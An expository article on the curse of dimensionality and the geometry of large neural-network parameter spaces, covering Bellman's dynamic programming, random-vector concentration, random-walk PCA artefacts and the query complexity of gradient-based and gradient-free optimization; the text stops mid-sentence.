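# The curse of dimensionality and the parameter spaces of large neural networks

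## The curse of dimensionality and the three spaces it is applied to

The curse of dimensionality is the rapid growth in a space's volume, and so in the work needed to search or sample it, as the number of dimensions rises. The American mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase in the 1950s for a difficulty in planning and control, and statisticians and computer scientists have since extended it to many other problems. It now often appears in arguments about neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights, and a list of a billion numbers is a point in a space of a billion dimensions. Some of these arguments hold, but others apply a fact about random points to a trained network, even though a trained network is not a random point in that space.

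### Bellman's tables

Bellman studied multi-stage decision processes, such as planning a production line or scheduling patients at a clinic, where each decision changes the situation for the next. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) describes the condition of such a system at any moment by a few numbers, the state variables. Finding the best plan by comparing all possible sequences of decisions turns a hundred-stage plan into a problem with at least a hundred unknowns. Bellman blamed this "price of excessive dimensionality" on "a demand for too much information", since a rule that gives the best decision for whatever state the system is in is enough, without knowing the whole sequence in advance. His method, dynamic programming, computes such a rule by solving the problem with one stage left, then with two, and so on.

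The method needs a table of the best achievable result from every state, with one axis for each state variable. With M values for each of N variables, the table has M^N entries (Bellman and Dreyfus, 1959, *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*). One variable was easy and two were feasible, but three variables at a hundred values each required a million entries, which was beyond the computers of the day. The name for this problem comes from the preface to Bellman's 1957 book *Dynamic Programming*. Ellis (2024), in *The Curse of Dimensionality*, quotes it from a 1956 technical report: "All this may be subsumed under the heading 'the curse of dimensionality'."

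Hardware has moved the barrier, though not very far. A million numbers now fit on any phone, but an illustration adapted from Bellman's *Adaptive Control Processes* (1961), with ten variables at a hundred values each, needs 10^20 entries. A coarser grid only delays the problem until there are more dimensions. With ten values per axis, a grid in three dimensions has 1,000 points and one in a hundred dimensions has 10^100. A machine that had checked 10^18 points a second since the Big Bang would have covered less than one part in 10^64 of the larger grid.

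These requirements apply to one procedure, though, and Bellman and Dreyfus wrote their paper to avoid it. They stored the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the function instead of the function's value at every grid point. In five dimensions, a grid with a hundred values per axis has 10^10 entries. Their polynomials needed 252 coefficients, or 3,003 for a finer approximation. The number of dimensions is the same in both cases, but the reduction depends on the function being smooth enough for such a polynomial to fit it.

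According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Curse of dimension*, the modern definition is that a problem suffers from the curse when the work required by even the best possible algorithm grows exponentially with the dimension d. The usual standard is the worst case, in which the algorithm must succeed on every function in a stated class. For example, an algorithm might have to compute the average of a function over a d-dimensional cube to within an error ε, knowing only a bound on the function and its first k derivatives. The number of points required grows like ε^(−d/k). For k = 1 and ε = 0.1 that is 10^d, the grid count again, up to a constant factor that may depend on d.

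The number of points needed to estimate a function's average no longer grows exponentially with d if the algorithm may pick its points at random and a bound on the expected error is good enough. About 100 points then give an expected error of 0.1 or less for any function that stays between −1 and 1, whether d is three or three billion. Minimizing a convex function (a bowl, with no separate dips) also avoids the curse, but minimizing an arbitrary function does not. A deep pit that occupies a 10^−50 share of the cube hardly changes the average, so an algorithm can miss the pit and still estimate the average well, but it has to find the pit to find the minimum.

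### One small network, three spaces

Much confusion about neural networks comes from running together three spaces that differ enormously in size. A network with one input, two internal units and one output is enough to separate them. It computes

f(x) = a₁·relu(w₁x + b₁) + a₂·relu(w₂x + b₂) + c,

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With w₁ = 1, b₁ = 0, a₁ = 1, w₂ = 1, b₂ = −1, a₂ = −2 and c = 0, the graph is a tent: flat at zero for negative x, up to a height of 1 at x = 1, then down again with slope −1.

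The *input space* is the set of possible values of x, which here is a line, with one dimension. The *parameter space* (also called weight space) is the set of possible settings of the seven numbers w₁, b₁, a₁, w₂, b₂, a₂ and c. It has seven dimensions, and the setting used for the tent above is one point in it. The *function space* is the set of possible input-output behaviours, which here are curves. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) calls the rule that assigns a curve to each parameter setting the parameter-function map, and in practice treats two functions as the same if they give the same outputs on some fixed dataset.

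That map sends many settings to the same curve. Swapping the two units, or doubling w₁ and b₁ while halving a₁, changes the point in parameter space but not the tent. This rescaling works for each unit separately and with any positive factor, so a two-dimensional sheet of parameter settings gives the same tent.

The redundancy is greater in other parts of parameter space. Suppose the only inputs that matter lie between 0 and 1, and set w₁ = 1 and b₁ = −2. The first unit then outputs zero on all of them, so small changes to w₁, b₁ and a₁ have no effect. The central observation of *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) is that, in networks built from relu units, the set of parameter settings that share one function has a higher dimension in some regions of parameter space than in others. Regions of equal volume can therefore differ in how much variety of behaviour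 they contain.

In Bellman's tables and the averaging bounds, the dimension is the number of arguments of a function. A network's arguments are its inputs, so these classical results concern input space. They imply that the number of examples needed to determine an arbitrary function can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. This does not mean that a network with a billion weights needs 10^(a billion) examples, because its weights are parameters, not inputs.

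Results on finding a lowest point apply to the space being searched, which for a network in training is parameter space. MLweb's *The curse of dimensionality* describes the crudest search, which evaluates many points and keeps the best, as hopeless in practice beyond five or six dimensions. Function space is the largest of the three, at least by counting. Ellis notes that n yes-or-no inputs have 2^n combinations and 2^(2^n) possible labellings, each a different function, so ten inputs give 1,024 combinations and about 10^308 functions.

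### Loss, gradient and training

Engineers choose a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples, and change the weights to reduce it, rather than searching parameter space by grid. Suppose the examples are the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), which the tent fits exactly, and the loss is the average squared error. The tent's loss is 0. Changing a₂ from −2 to −1 raises the output at x = 2 from 0 to 1, and the loss becomes 1/3.

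The *gradient* is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. At this second setting, the rates for w₁, b₁, a₁, w₂, b₂, a₂ and c are 4/3, 2/3, 4/3, −4/3, −2/3, 2/3 and 2/3. *Gradient descent* subtracts a small multiple of its rate from each weight. With a multiple of 0.05, one step reduces the loss from 0.333 to about 0.104. A grid with ten values for each of the seven weights would have ten million points. Large networks use *stochastic* gradient descent and related methods, which estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples at a time.

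The loss, taken as a function of position in parameter space, is the *loss landscape*. The picture of hills and valleys comes from two dimensions and can mislead in seven, let alone in billions. It also shows parameter space, not function space. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a local minimum in parameter space need not be one in function space, as the small network shows. Suppose w₁ = w₂ = 0 and b₁ = b₂ = −1, so that both units are off, and c = 1/3, the average of the three target values. The loss is 2/9, and no small change of the parameters reduces it, because both units stay off. Yet the network can represent every blend of this flat line with the tent, and along those blends the loss falls steadily to zero. Gradient descent that starts at these parameters stays there, although the network can represent better functions arbitrarily close to the flat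 line.

In *Multi-Dimensional Maximization and Dynamic Programming*, a RAND Corporation paper, Bellman (1957) called iterative techniques such as the gradient method "only occasionally successful" on nonlinear problems. Researchers have since used gradient descent to train neural networks far larger than anyone had in mind in 1957.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model, which anyone may download and modify (Lv 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives 2.8 trillion weights, up from a trillion in its 2025 predecessor. Only 104 billion are active at a time, because Kimi K3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which runs only some of its parts on each piece of text. Smaller open models are still enormous by Bellman's standards. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring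 for Open-Weight LLMs*, lists Trinity Large, from the American start-up Arcee AI, at 400 billion weights and Trinity Mini at 26 billion. For Trinity Mini, the number of points in a grid with ten values per weight would be a 1 followed by 26 billion zeros.

Developers train such models in two phases. In *pretraining*, they start from random weights and train the network to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, across a vast body of text. Moonshot AI's report *Kimi K2* (2025) states that the predecessor model was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. In *fine-tuning*, they start from the pretrained weights and train further, on chosen examples or with rewards for good answers. *Kimi K2* calls this phase post-training and describes several stages of it, including reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Pretraining therefore begins at a random point in parameter space,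 while fine-tuning begins at a point already reached by training on an enormous amount of data.

### Generic claims

Most of what mathematicians know about high-dimensional spaces takes the form of *generic claims*, which are true of almost every point or direction under a stated probability distribution. For example, lengths and angles hardly vary between random vectors in high dimension. A generic claim may fail for points that are not drawn from its stated distribution. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is irrational with probability one, but every number a computer stores in ordinary digital form is rational, including every weight of every network. The generic claim is correct, but it doesn't apply to stored numbers because they aren't drawn from the uniform distribution.

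Network theory also has generic claims. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) studies networks with a single layer of internal units and a smooth S-shaped function in place of relu. For almost all parameter settings, the other settings that compute the same function form a simple, well-documented family. A "vanishing minority" of settings have redundant units, and their families are much richer. This minority has zero volume, but that does not settle whether training ends up in or near it.

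A claim about almost all points or directions can be informative about one trained network if the procedure that produced the network isn't much more likely than uniform sampling to pick an exception. Suppose the claim fails only on a share δ of the space's volume, and the procedure picks a point from any region with probability at most K times that region's share of the volume. Then it picks an exception with probability at most Kδ, which is small if K is modest and δ is tiny.

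*High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2020), a review of the benefits of high dimension, proves results of roughly this type about when a flat boundary can separate one data point from many others. In its theorems, K may even grow exponentially with the dimension, provided the exceptional set shrinks faster. According to the paper, most generalizations still require that sets of relatively small volume not have large probability.

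Successful training breaks that condition because it reaches settings that random draws would practically never find. Suppose the exceptions to some claim fill a 10^−50 share of parameter space, and training always ends somewhere in a region with a 10^−60 share. Then K is at least 10^60, and the bound on the probability of an exception is at least 10^10. A bound above 1 excludes nothing, so only evidence about training or about that region can show whether the trained network satisfies the generic claim.

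Developers draw a network's initial weights at random, so generic claims about the distribution they used apply to the starting point. When a researcher adds random noise to a trained network, the direction of the change is random even though the trained weights are not, so claims about almost all directions from those weights apply. Such claims need not apply to the gradient, because the loss determines its direction.

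Theorists often assume that the data are random as well. A theorem may hold for almost all datasets with random labels and fail for images of digits. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) compared the loss landscape of a small task with randomized data to those of natural tasks, each of which was to tell two handwritten digits apart. The randomized landscape had qualitative features that the selected digit tasks lacked, so it was not simply a harder version of the natural ones. A result derived for random data may therefore describe a geometry that the randomization created. Whether the same holds for other tasks and architectures is open.

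Even with random data, "almost all solutions" may be the wrong population to study. Statistical physicists have computed the properties of typical solutions for decades. In *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, Zecchina and Perrupato (2026) review models from that field and connect learning with rare regions where solutions lie unusually close together. These regions matter more than typical solutions for what an algorithm can reach.

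## Lengths, angles and volumes in billions of dimensions

Most generic claims about parameter spaces rest on a few facts about random vectors. The proofs use little more than averages over many coordinates, but the numbers become extreme at the size of a language model. The example here is d = 7 billion, about the number of weights in Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba that is small by current standards.

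### The length of a random vector

Suppose each of a vector's d coordinates is drawn independently from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The vector's squared length is the sum of the squared coordinates. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the squared length has mean d and variance 2d (Wegner, 2021, *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*). At d = 7 billion, the squared length is about 7 billion, with a standard deviation of about 118,000.

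The length varies much less than the squared length, because a small change s in the squared length changes the length by only about s/(2√d). The squared length has a standard deviation of √(2d), so the length has a standard deviation of about 1/√2 in any high dimension. A Gaussian vector in 7 billion dimensions therefore has a length of about 83,700 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, less than one part in 100,000. In Wegner's simulations, 100 random vectors had an average length of 10.10 in a hundred dimensions and 1,000.03 in a million, and the variance of the length was about 0.5 both times.

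Vershynin proves in *High-Dimensional Probability* that the length stays in a shell of constant thickness around √d even if the coordinates are not Gaussian, as long as they are independent, have a mean square of 1 and rarely take extreme values. Independence matters more than the shape of the distribution. If all 7 billion coordinates were copies of a single Gaussian number, the length would be √d times the absolute value of that number, which could be close to 0 or to 3.

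Most cases lie between these two. Suppose the vector is Gaussian but has variance λ₁ along one direction, λ₂ along the next, and so on. Its squared length then has mean Σλ and variance 2Σλ². The relative spread of the squared length is √(2/r), where

r = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

acts as an effective number of dimensions. It equals d when all the variances are equal. If one direction has as much variance as all the others together, r falls from 7 billion to 4, and the length no longer concentrates at all.

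Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, rely on the nearly constant length of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors in an experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B. In each round they made 30 noisy copies of the model, adding 0.001 times a standard Gaussian vector to its weights, and scored every copy on a set of puzzles. Each copy lay about 84 from the original, on a thin shell that they liken to a "soap bubble". If the loss curves upward by the same amount h in every direction, the curvature adds hR²/2 to the loss at distance R. Because R² varies by only one part in 59,000, this increase is almost the same for every copy. It cancels when the copies are compared, and the remaining differences come from the gradient. Real loss landscapes curve far more in some directions than in others, so the cancellation is less exact in practice.

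### Angles and overlaps

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Dividing it by the two lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For two independent standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, the inner product has mean 0 and variance d, so in 7 billion dimensions its typical size is about 83,700. The product of the two lengths is about 7 billion, so the typical cosine is about 0.000012, and the angle typically differs from 90 degrees by less than a thousandth of a degree.

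Only one of the two vectors has to be random. If the coordinate axes are rotated so that the fixed vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of that vector's coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d, so the cosine has a typical size of 1/√d. The fixed vector can be anything, including the gradient at a trained network. The argument does not apply to the angle between two vectors that both come out of training, because neither has a random direction.

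Dailey and colleagues split each noise vector into a part along the gradient, which is a Gaussian number of typical size 1, and a part at right angles to it, which has size √(d − 1). With their noise scale of 0.001, a copy at a distance of 84 from the original has moved only about 0.001 along the gradient, and half of the copies have moved in the wrong direction.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions that are exactly at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly so. Wegner proves that among n random points in a ball of radius 1, every pair has an inner product of at most √(6 ln n)/√(d − 1) with probability at least 1 − 1/n. For a million points in 7 billion dimensions, the bound is 0.00011, and it covers all 500 billion pairs at once. The bound is still below 0.01 for 10^50,000 points.

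Unequal variances weaken this result, as they do the result on length. A formula in Vershynin gives Σλ² as the mean square of the inner product, so cosines are of order 1/√r instead of 1/√d. In the example where one direction has half the variance, the cosine between two independent vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.3, because both have a large component along that direction.

The same symmetry gives the average overlap between a random direction and a subspace. We can rotate the axes so that a fixed k-dimensional subspace lies along the first k of them. A random unit vector has an average squared coordinate of 1/d on each axis, so its projection onto the subspace has an average squared length of k/d. In 7 billion dimensions, a 1,000-dimensional subspace captures on average about 1.4 × 10^−7 of the squared length, and a million-dimensional subspace captures about 1.4 × 10^−4. Capturing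 half requires a subspace of 3.5 billion dimensions.

This makes k/d a useful baseline. If a thousand-dimensional subspace holds a tenth of the squared length of some change to a model's weights, that is 700,000 times what a random direction would give, so something other than chance has aligned the two. The baseline does not predict trained changes, because training on a loss determines the update, which need not behave like a random direction. Fine-tuning on a harmless task may therefore affect a model's safety behaviour even if the safety-related directions are low-dimensional and take up almost none of the space. The subspace must also be chosen independently of the vector, since one picked after seeing the vector can capture all of its squared length with k = 1.

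### Volume near the surface

Shrinking a d-dimensional ball to a fraction 1 − ε of its radius multiplies its volume by (1 − ε)^d, which is at most e^(−εd). The rest of the original volume lies in the outer shell. In three dimensions, the outer 1% of the radius holds about 3% of the volume. In 7 billion dimensions, it holds all but roughly 10^(−30 million) of the volume, and the outer billionth of the radius alone holds 99.9%. For a ball the size of the Earth, that billionth would be about 6 millimetres thick.

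The same calculation works for any region, round or not, that contains the straight line from its centre to each of its points, because shrinking such a region towards its centre scales its volume in the same way. If a basin, a region of low loss around a trained network, has this property, nearly all of its volume is close to its edge.

A point picked uniformly from the region is therefore almost certain to lie near the edge. Training does not pick points uniformly, so a trained network can sit deep inside its basin.

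A Gaussian's density is highest at the origin, yet a random vector in high dimension is almost never found near it, because that region contains almost no volume. The density at distance R from the origin is proportional to e^(−R²/2), while the surface area of a sphere of radius R grows like R^(d−1). The distribution of the vector's length is proportional to the product of the two, which peaks at R = √(d − 1). In 7 billion dimensions this is about 83,700, the same length that adding up squares gave.

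### Distances between points

The difference between two independent Gaussian vectors is also Gaussian, with twice the variance. In 7 billion dimensions, any two such vectors are therefore about 118,000 apart, with a spread of about 1. If one is a query and the others are data, the nearest data point is barely closer than the farthest. The noisy copies of Qwen 2.5 7B are likewise all about 84 from the original and about 118 from each other.

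In 1999, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues gave a general condition for this *distance concentration* in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*. The condition concerns the distance from a random query to a random data point. If the variance of this distance, divided by its squared mean, goes to zero as the dimension grows, then the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest goes to 1 for any fixed number of data points. They tested how soon the effect sets in with a million points that had independent uniform coordinates. The farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, around ten times as far in ten dimensions, and only four times as far in twenty.

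Independent coordinates are the simplest way to meet the condition, but weaker assumptions are enough. In one workload that Beyer and colleagues simulated, each coordinate was half the previous one plus a new random number, so all the coordinates were correlated. The results were almost the same as with independent coordinates. In another, each point had up to a hundred coordinates, all determined by two random numbers. Those points lay on a plane, and the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest stayed at its two-dimensional value as the number of coordinates grew.

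How tightly distances concentrate therefore depends on how many independent sources of variation the data have, not on how many numbers describe each point. For Gaussian data, the condition is that r grows without limit, which can happen very slowly. Beyer and colleagues list a case that meets their condition, in which the i-th coordinate has variance 1/i. Yet at 7 billion coordinates, r is only about 330, and squared distances still vary by about 8%.

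Data that fall into tight clusters also avoid this loss of contrast, provided that the query belongs to one of the clusters, because that cluster is closer to the query than the rest. Real data can be somewhere in between. Beyer and colleagues studied about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers that summarized its colours. For 15% of queries, at least half of the images were within three times the distance to the nearest one. The contrast was still present, but much weaker than intuition from two or three dimensions suggests.

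### What high dimension makes easier

Statisticians also speak of "blessings of dimensionality". Most of these come from *concentration of measure*, which means that a function that depends only a little on each of many independent coordinates is almost constant. If a function of a standard Gaussian vector changes by at most 1 when the vector moves a distance of 1, the probability that it differs from its mean by more than t is at most 2e^(−t²/2), for every d. Two random points in 7 billion dimensions are about 118,000 apart, so the function's values at those points could differ by that much, but they typically differ by about 1. Length is a function of this kind, which also explains why its spread does not grow with d.

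The deviations this bound allows grow in proportion to the function's maximum steepness. They are a thousand times larger for a function that can change by 1,000 per unit of distance than for one that can change by 1, so the bound is weak for a loss that is very steep along even one direction.

Near-constant lengths also make it possible to compress data. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, published in 1984, states that a linear map can take any n points in a space of any dimension into a constant multiple of (ln n)/ε² dimensions without changing any squared distance between them by more than a fraction ε. For 1,000 points and an error of 10%, about 6,000 dimensions are enough, whether the points started in a million dimensions or in 7 billion.

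A random projection approximately preserves the distances between the points, and the k/d overlap explains why. Projecting the difference between two of the points onto a random k-dimensional subspace keeps about k/d of its squared length, with a relative spread of √(2/k), and multiplying by d/k restores the original scale. With k = 6,000 the spread is 1.8%, so a 10% error in squared length is more than five standard deviations from the mean. Errors that large are rare enough that all 499,500 pairs stay within 10% with a probability above 90%.

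The lemma requires only that the points be chosen without knowledge of the projection. The randomness comes from the projection, which the researcher controls, so the result applies to trained networks as well as random ones. However, the projection preserves only distances. A model's loss can change greatly over a short distance in one direction and hardly at all over a long distance in another, and the compressed points alone are not enough to tell these directions apart.

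### Random processes that look structured

Researchers often draw a picture of training by saving a network's weights at many moments and applying *principal component analysis* (PCA). The first component is the direction along which the saved points spread most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining spread, and so on. The pictures often show a smooth curve, with most of the variance in the first two components, but this does not by itself show that training takes place on a surface of very few dimensions.

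Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, calculated the PCA of a random walk with independent steps. In the limit of many steps and far more dimensions than steps, component k accounts for a fraction 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component alone accounts for about 61%, the second for 15%, and the first twelve together for about 95%, so the walk appears to have a preferred direction even though it has none.

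This happens because the steps are all nearly at right angles to each other when the dimension is much larger than the number of steps. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two positions on the walk is then proportional to the number of steps between them. All such walks therefore have the same distances between positions. These distances determine the path's shape apart from its orientation, so PCA returns the same curves each time. After t of n steps, the position along component k follows cos(πkt/n), and plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results matched these curves very closely.

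Nearly every step of the walk goes in a new direction, so the walk is not low-dimensional in any useful sense. A second walk would again have about 61% of its variance in the first component, but if the steps have no preferred direction, that component would be nearly orthogonal to the first component of the earlier walk.

They also added a pull towards a minimum, as a crude model of training with noisy gradients. At each step the walker moves a fraction α of the way towards the minimum and then takes a random step of typical length 1. In high dimension the random steps are almost at right angles to the walker's position, so each adds about 1 to the squared distance D². The distance settles where the pull and the steps balance, at D² = (1 − α)²D² + 1, or D = 1/√(α(2 − α)). For α = 0.01 the walker ends up about seven step lengths from the minimum. In one or two dimensions it would keep passing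 close to the minimum, but in high dimension it wanders over a sphere around the minimum and almost never comes near it. This calculation assumes an equal pull in all directions. If the pull varies, the directions with the weakest pull dominate the PCA picture.

To compare this with real training, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, for 150,000 steps. PCA on the full weights was infeasible, so they first randomly projected the weights to 30,000 dimensions, using the idea behind the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The variances generally matched those of a random walk, and the curves looked almost identical. However, the first component held a larger share of the variance than in a random walk, particularly at the end of training. They interpreted the excess as drift, meaning that the network keeps moving in a consistent direction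 over long stretches. A linear classifier they trained on small images behaved more like the random walk with a pull.

A first principal component that explains 61% of the variance is therefore not evidence of structure, and only departures from the random-walk pattern are informative about the network. Training that resembles the pattern is not necessarily aimless, since a random walk would not have taught ResNet-50-v2 to classify images.

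The premises behind these results fail in different ways once training has acted on the weights:

| Fact | Premise | What breaks the premise in a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| A random vector has length close to √d | Independent coordinates with mean square 1, or more generally variance shared among very many directions | Training adjusts the weights together, and a few directions may carry much of the change |
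| Two directions have a cosine of order 1/√d | At least one direction is uniformly random and independent of the other | The same loss or the same data shapes both directions |
| A unit vector has squared overlap k/d with a k-dimensional subspace | A uniformly random vector, and a subspace chosen independently of it | The loss selects the vector, and researchers often compute the subspace from the same model |
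| Almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so a random point does too | A uniform choice from the ball | Training does not sample uniformly |
| All distances between points are nearly equal | The spread of the distance is small relative to its mean, as with many nearly independent coordinates | Networks that share a starting point can form clusters, and few factors may account for their differences |
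| A random projection preserves distances (Johnson–Lindenstrauss) | A finite set of points, fixed before the draw of the projection | Nothing in training breaks it, but it does not preserve the loss |
| PCA puts about 61% of a path's variance in one component | Independent steps with mean zero, spread over far more dimensions than there are steps | A consistent gradient adds drift, and a pull towards a minimum flattens the later components |

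## Searching a parameter space with and without gradients

A random change to a large model's weights is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so very little of it goes downhill. How much harder this makes a search depends on its goal and what it can measure. Finding the lowest point of an arbitrary function takes a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, d. Reaching a point where the gradient is small takes a number of gradient steps that need not grow with d. A search that can measure only the loss, and must estimate the gradient from it, needs about d times as many evaluations in the worst case.

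Theorists measure the work a search requires by the number of queries the algorithm needs in the worst case. The algorithm has no access to the function's formula. In each query, it submits a point to an "oracle", which returns the function's value there, or both the value and the gradient. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, trace this way of counting to the mathematicians A. S. Nemirovski and D. B. Yudin.

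### The lowest point of an arbitrary function

Suppose each of d weights ranges from 0 to 1, and the loss changes by at most K times the largest change in any one weight. A grid search can then find a loss within ε of the minimum by dividing this d-dimensional cube into cells with sides of at most 2ε/K and evaluating the loss at the centre of each. The lowest point lies in some cell, and each of its weights differs from the centre's by at most ε/K, so the loss at that centre is within ε of the minimum. *High Dimensional Optimization through the Lens of Machine Learning* (Benning, 2021) gives the number of cells as (⌊K/(2ε)⌋ + 1)^d. With K = 2 and ε = 0.01, there are 101 cells along each axis, so eleven weights need about 10^22 evaluations.

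No method does much better than a grid on this class of functions. Suppose an adversary, which textbooks call a resisting oracle, answers 0 to every query. While at least two cells remain unvisited, the algorithm cannot safely name any point as the lowest, because the adversary can still place a pit of depth ε in an unvisited cell away from the named point. The earlier answers remain true, but the named point is then ε above the minimum. Gradients would not help, since the function is flat at every point queried.

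Smoothness helps somewhat, because a smooth pit cannot be both deep and narrow. If the first p derivatives have a fixed bound, a pit of depth ε must be at least about ε^(1/p) wide, so the cube has room for about (1/ε)^(d/p) separate pits. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) cites Nemirovski and Yudin's proof that the worst-case number of queries grows at least this fast, even if the oracle returns every derivative at each point. For p = 2, ε = 0.01 and a hundred weights, that is about 10^100 queries. Kesari and Honorio (2020), in *First Order Methods take Exponential Time to Converge to Global Minimizers*, reached a similar conclusion for methods that use gradients, by treating optimization as the statistical problem of identifying one function within a family.

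These proofs rely on functions whose values in one place give no information about their values elsewhere. The losses of real networks cannot be like that everywhere. If the loss were flat except in a small region around each good setting, gradient descent from a random start would almost never find one, but developers routinely train networks this way.

The bounds also apply only to algorithms that do not have access to the function's formula. Gasnikov and colleagues describe how "interior-point" methods, which exploit the known structure of a convex problem, outperformed methods that were provably the best possible with an oracle. However, training can still be hard when the network and the data are fully known, as Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*. Their network has two internal units and one output unit, each of which outputs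 one of two values depending on whether a weighted sum passes a threshold. Deciding whether any weights classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every dataset unless P = NP. The datasets in such a proof encode a hard combinatorial puzzle, and nothing suggests that collections of images or text do the same.

### A point where the gradient is small

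Gradient descent settles for a more modest target. Suppose that moving a distance r changes the gradient by a vector of length at most Lr, so that the loss never curves by more than L in any direction. Then, for any two points x and y,

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (L/2)‖y − x‖².

This inequality is the *descent lemma*. Take the step y = x − ∇f(x)/L. The middle term becomes −‖∇f(x)‖²/L and the last becomes ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L), so the loss falls by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L). Let Δ be the height of the starting loss above its lowest possible value. As long as the gradient is longer than ε, each step removes at least ε²/(2L), and the steps together cannot remove more than Δ. Gradient descent therefore meets a gradient of length ε or less within

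2LΔ/ε²

steps. The dimension does not appear. With L = 100, Δ = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 200,000 steps, whether the network has seven weights or 7 billion.

Carmon and colleagues proved that no algorithm improves on this rate by more than a constant factor for functions of this class, even if it makes random choices and receives all higher derivatives. The functions in their proof need many dimensions, more than twice the number of queries for deterministic algorithms. Other methods do better in low dimensions. A grid-based method that they cite needs only about 1/ε queries in two dimensions, but its complexity in d dimensions is at least 2^d. *The Adaptive Complexity of Finding a Stationary Point* (2025) extends the lower bound to algorithms that submit many queries at once, so parallel computing does not reduce the number of rounds in high dimensions either.

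A small gradient does not guarantee a low loss. In the small network, for example, the gradient was zero when both units were off. Saddle points also have zero gradient, but gradient descent usually escapes them if it starts from a random point.

The constants can also depend on dimension. For a single linear unit with d inputs, all equal to 1, and loss ½(w₁ + … + w_d − y)², the curvature is 1 along any one weight but d along the direction in which all the weights increase equally. So L = d, and the upper bound on the number of steps grows in proportion to d. Dividing the inputs by √d brings L back to 1, so in this case the dependence on dimension came from the scale of the inputs.

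The starting loss can also have a hidden dependence on the dimension. If each of d weights starts at a distance of 1 from its best value and adds a separate quadratic term with curvature 1 to the loss, then Δ = d/2. Language models avoid this because their loss is an average over tokens. A model that starts by giving 150,000 possible tokens equal probability has a loss of ln 150,000, about 11.9, however many weights it has.

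*The Adaptive Complexity of Finding a Stationary Point* gives the number of stochastic gradient queries needed as order 1/ε² + σ²/ε⁴, which stochastic gradient descent attains. Here σ² measures the squared length of the gradient noise, which is a sum over all the weights, so the number of weights can also affect the search through the noise.

Relu networks violate the assumption that a finite L exists, because their loss has kinks where the gradient jumps. *On the Complexity of Deterministic Nonsmooth and Nonconvex Optimization* (2022) proves that without smoothness, the computation that deterministic algorithms need depends on the dimension even when they receive gradients. Even on a smooth loss, L limits how fast gradient descent can progress. Benning shows this for a quadratic bowl. Along a principal direction with curvature λ, a step of size h multiplies the distance to the minimum by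 1 − hλ, so the iteration diverges if h exceeds 2/λ. The most curved direction therefore limits the step size for all the others, which makes progress along nearly flat directions slow.

### Why a gradient costs only a few evaluations

Counting queries ignores how much computation each one takes. A gradient in 7 billion dimensions has 7 billion numbers, and the obvious way to get them is to nudge one weight at a time and re-evaluate the loss. If each evaluation took one second, this would take about 222 years.

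*Backpropagation* computes the same numbers in one backward sweep through the calculation. In the tent network with a₂ changed to −1, the only error is at x = 2, where the output is 1 too high and the two units output 2 and 1. Because the loss averages the squared errors over three examples, it changes with the output at a rate of 2/3, which is also the rate for c. Multiplying 2/3 by the units' outputs gives the rates for a₁ and a₂, which are 4/3 and 2/3. Multiplying 2/3 by a₁ and a₂ gives the rates for b₁ and b₂, which are 2/3 and −2/3. Multiplying those by x gives 4/3 and −4/3 for w₁ and w₂. Computing all seven rates took six multiplications, compared with four for the output.

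The backward sweep saves work through reuse. Thousands of weights may affect the loss through the same intermediate number, and the sweep computes the loss's rate of change with respect to that number only once. Each multiplication in the forward calculation leads to two in the backward one, so the total work stays within a small multiple of the original, whatever the number of weights. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, puts the multiple at four or less for any function that a program computes by an explicit sequence of differentiable operations, a result known as the *cheap gradient principle*. The backward sweep requires extra memory because it uses the intermediate results of the forward calculation.

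Backpropagation needs the formula for the loss, so an algorithm that receives only loss values can't use it. Such an algorithm needs more loss evaluations as the number of parameters grows.

### Gradients from loss values alone

Some scores have no useful gradient. Whether a model solved a puzzle is a yes-or-no outcome, and old simulation software may return only a number. A search can still estimate a slope by trying a random change. Draw a standard Gaussian vector u, evaluate the loss at x and at x + μu for a small μ, and form

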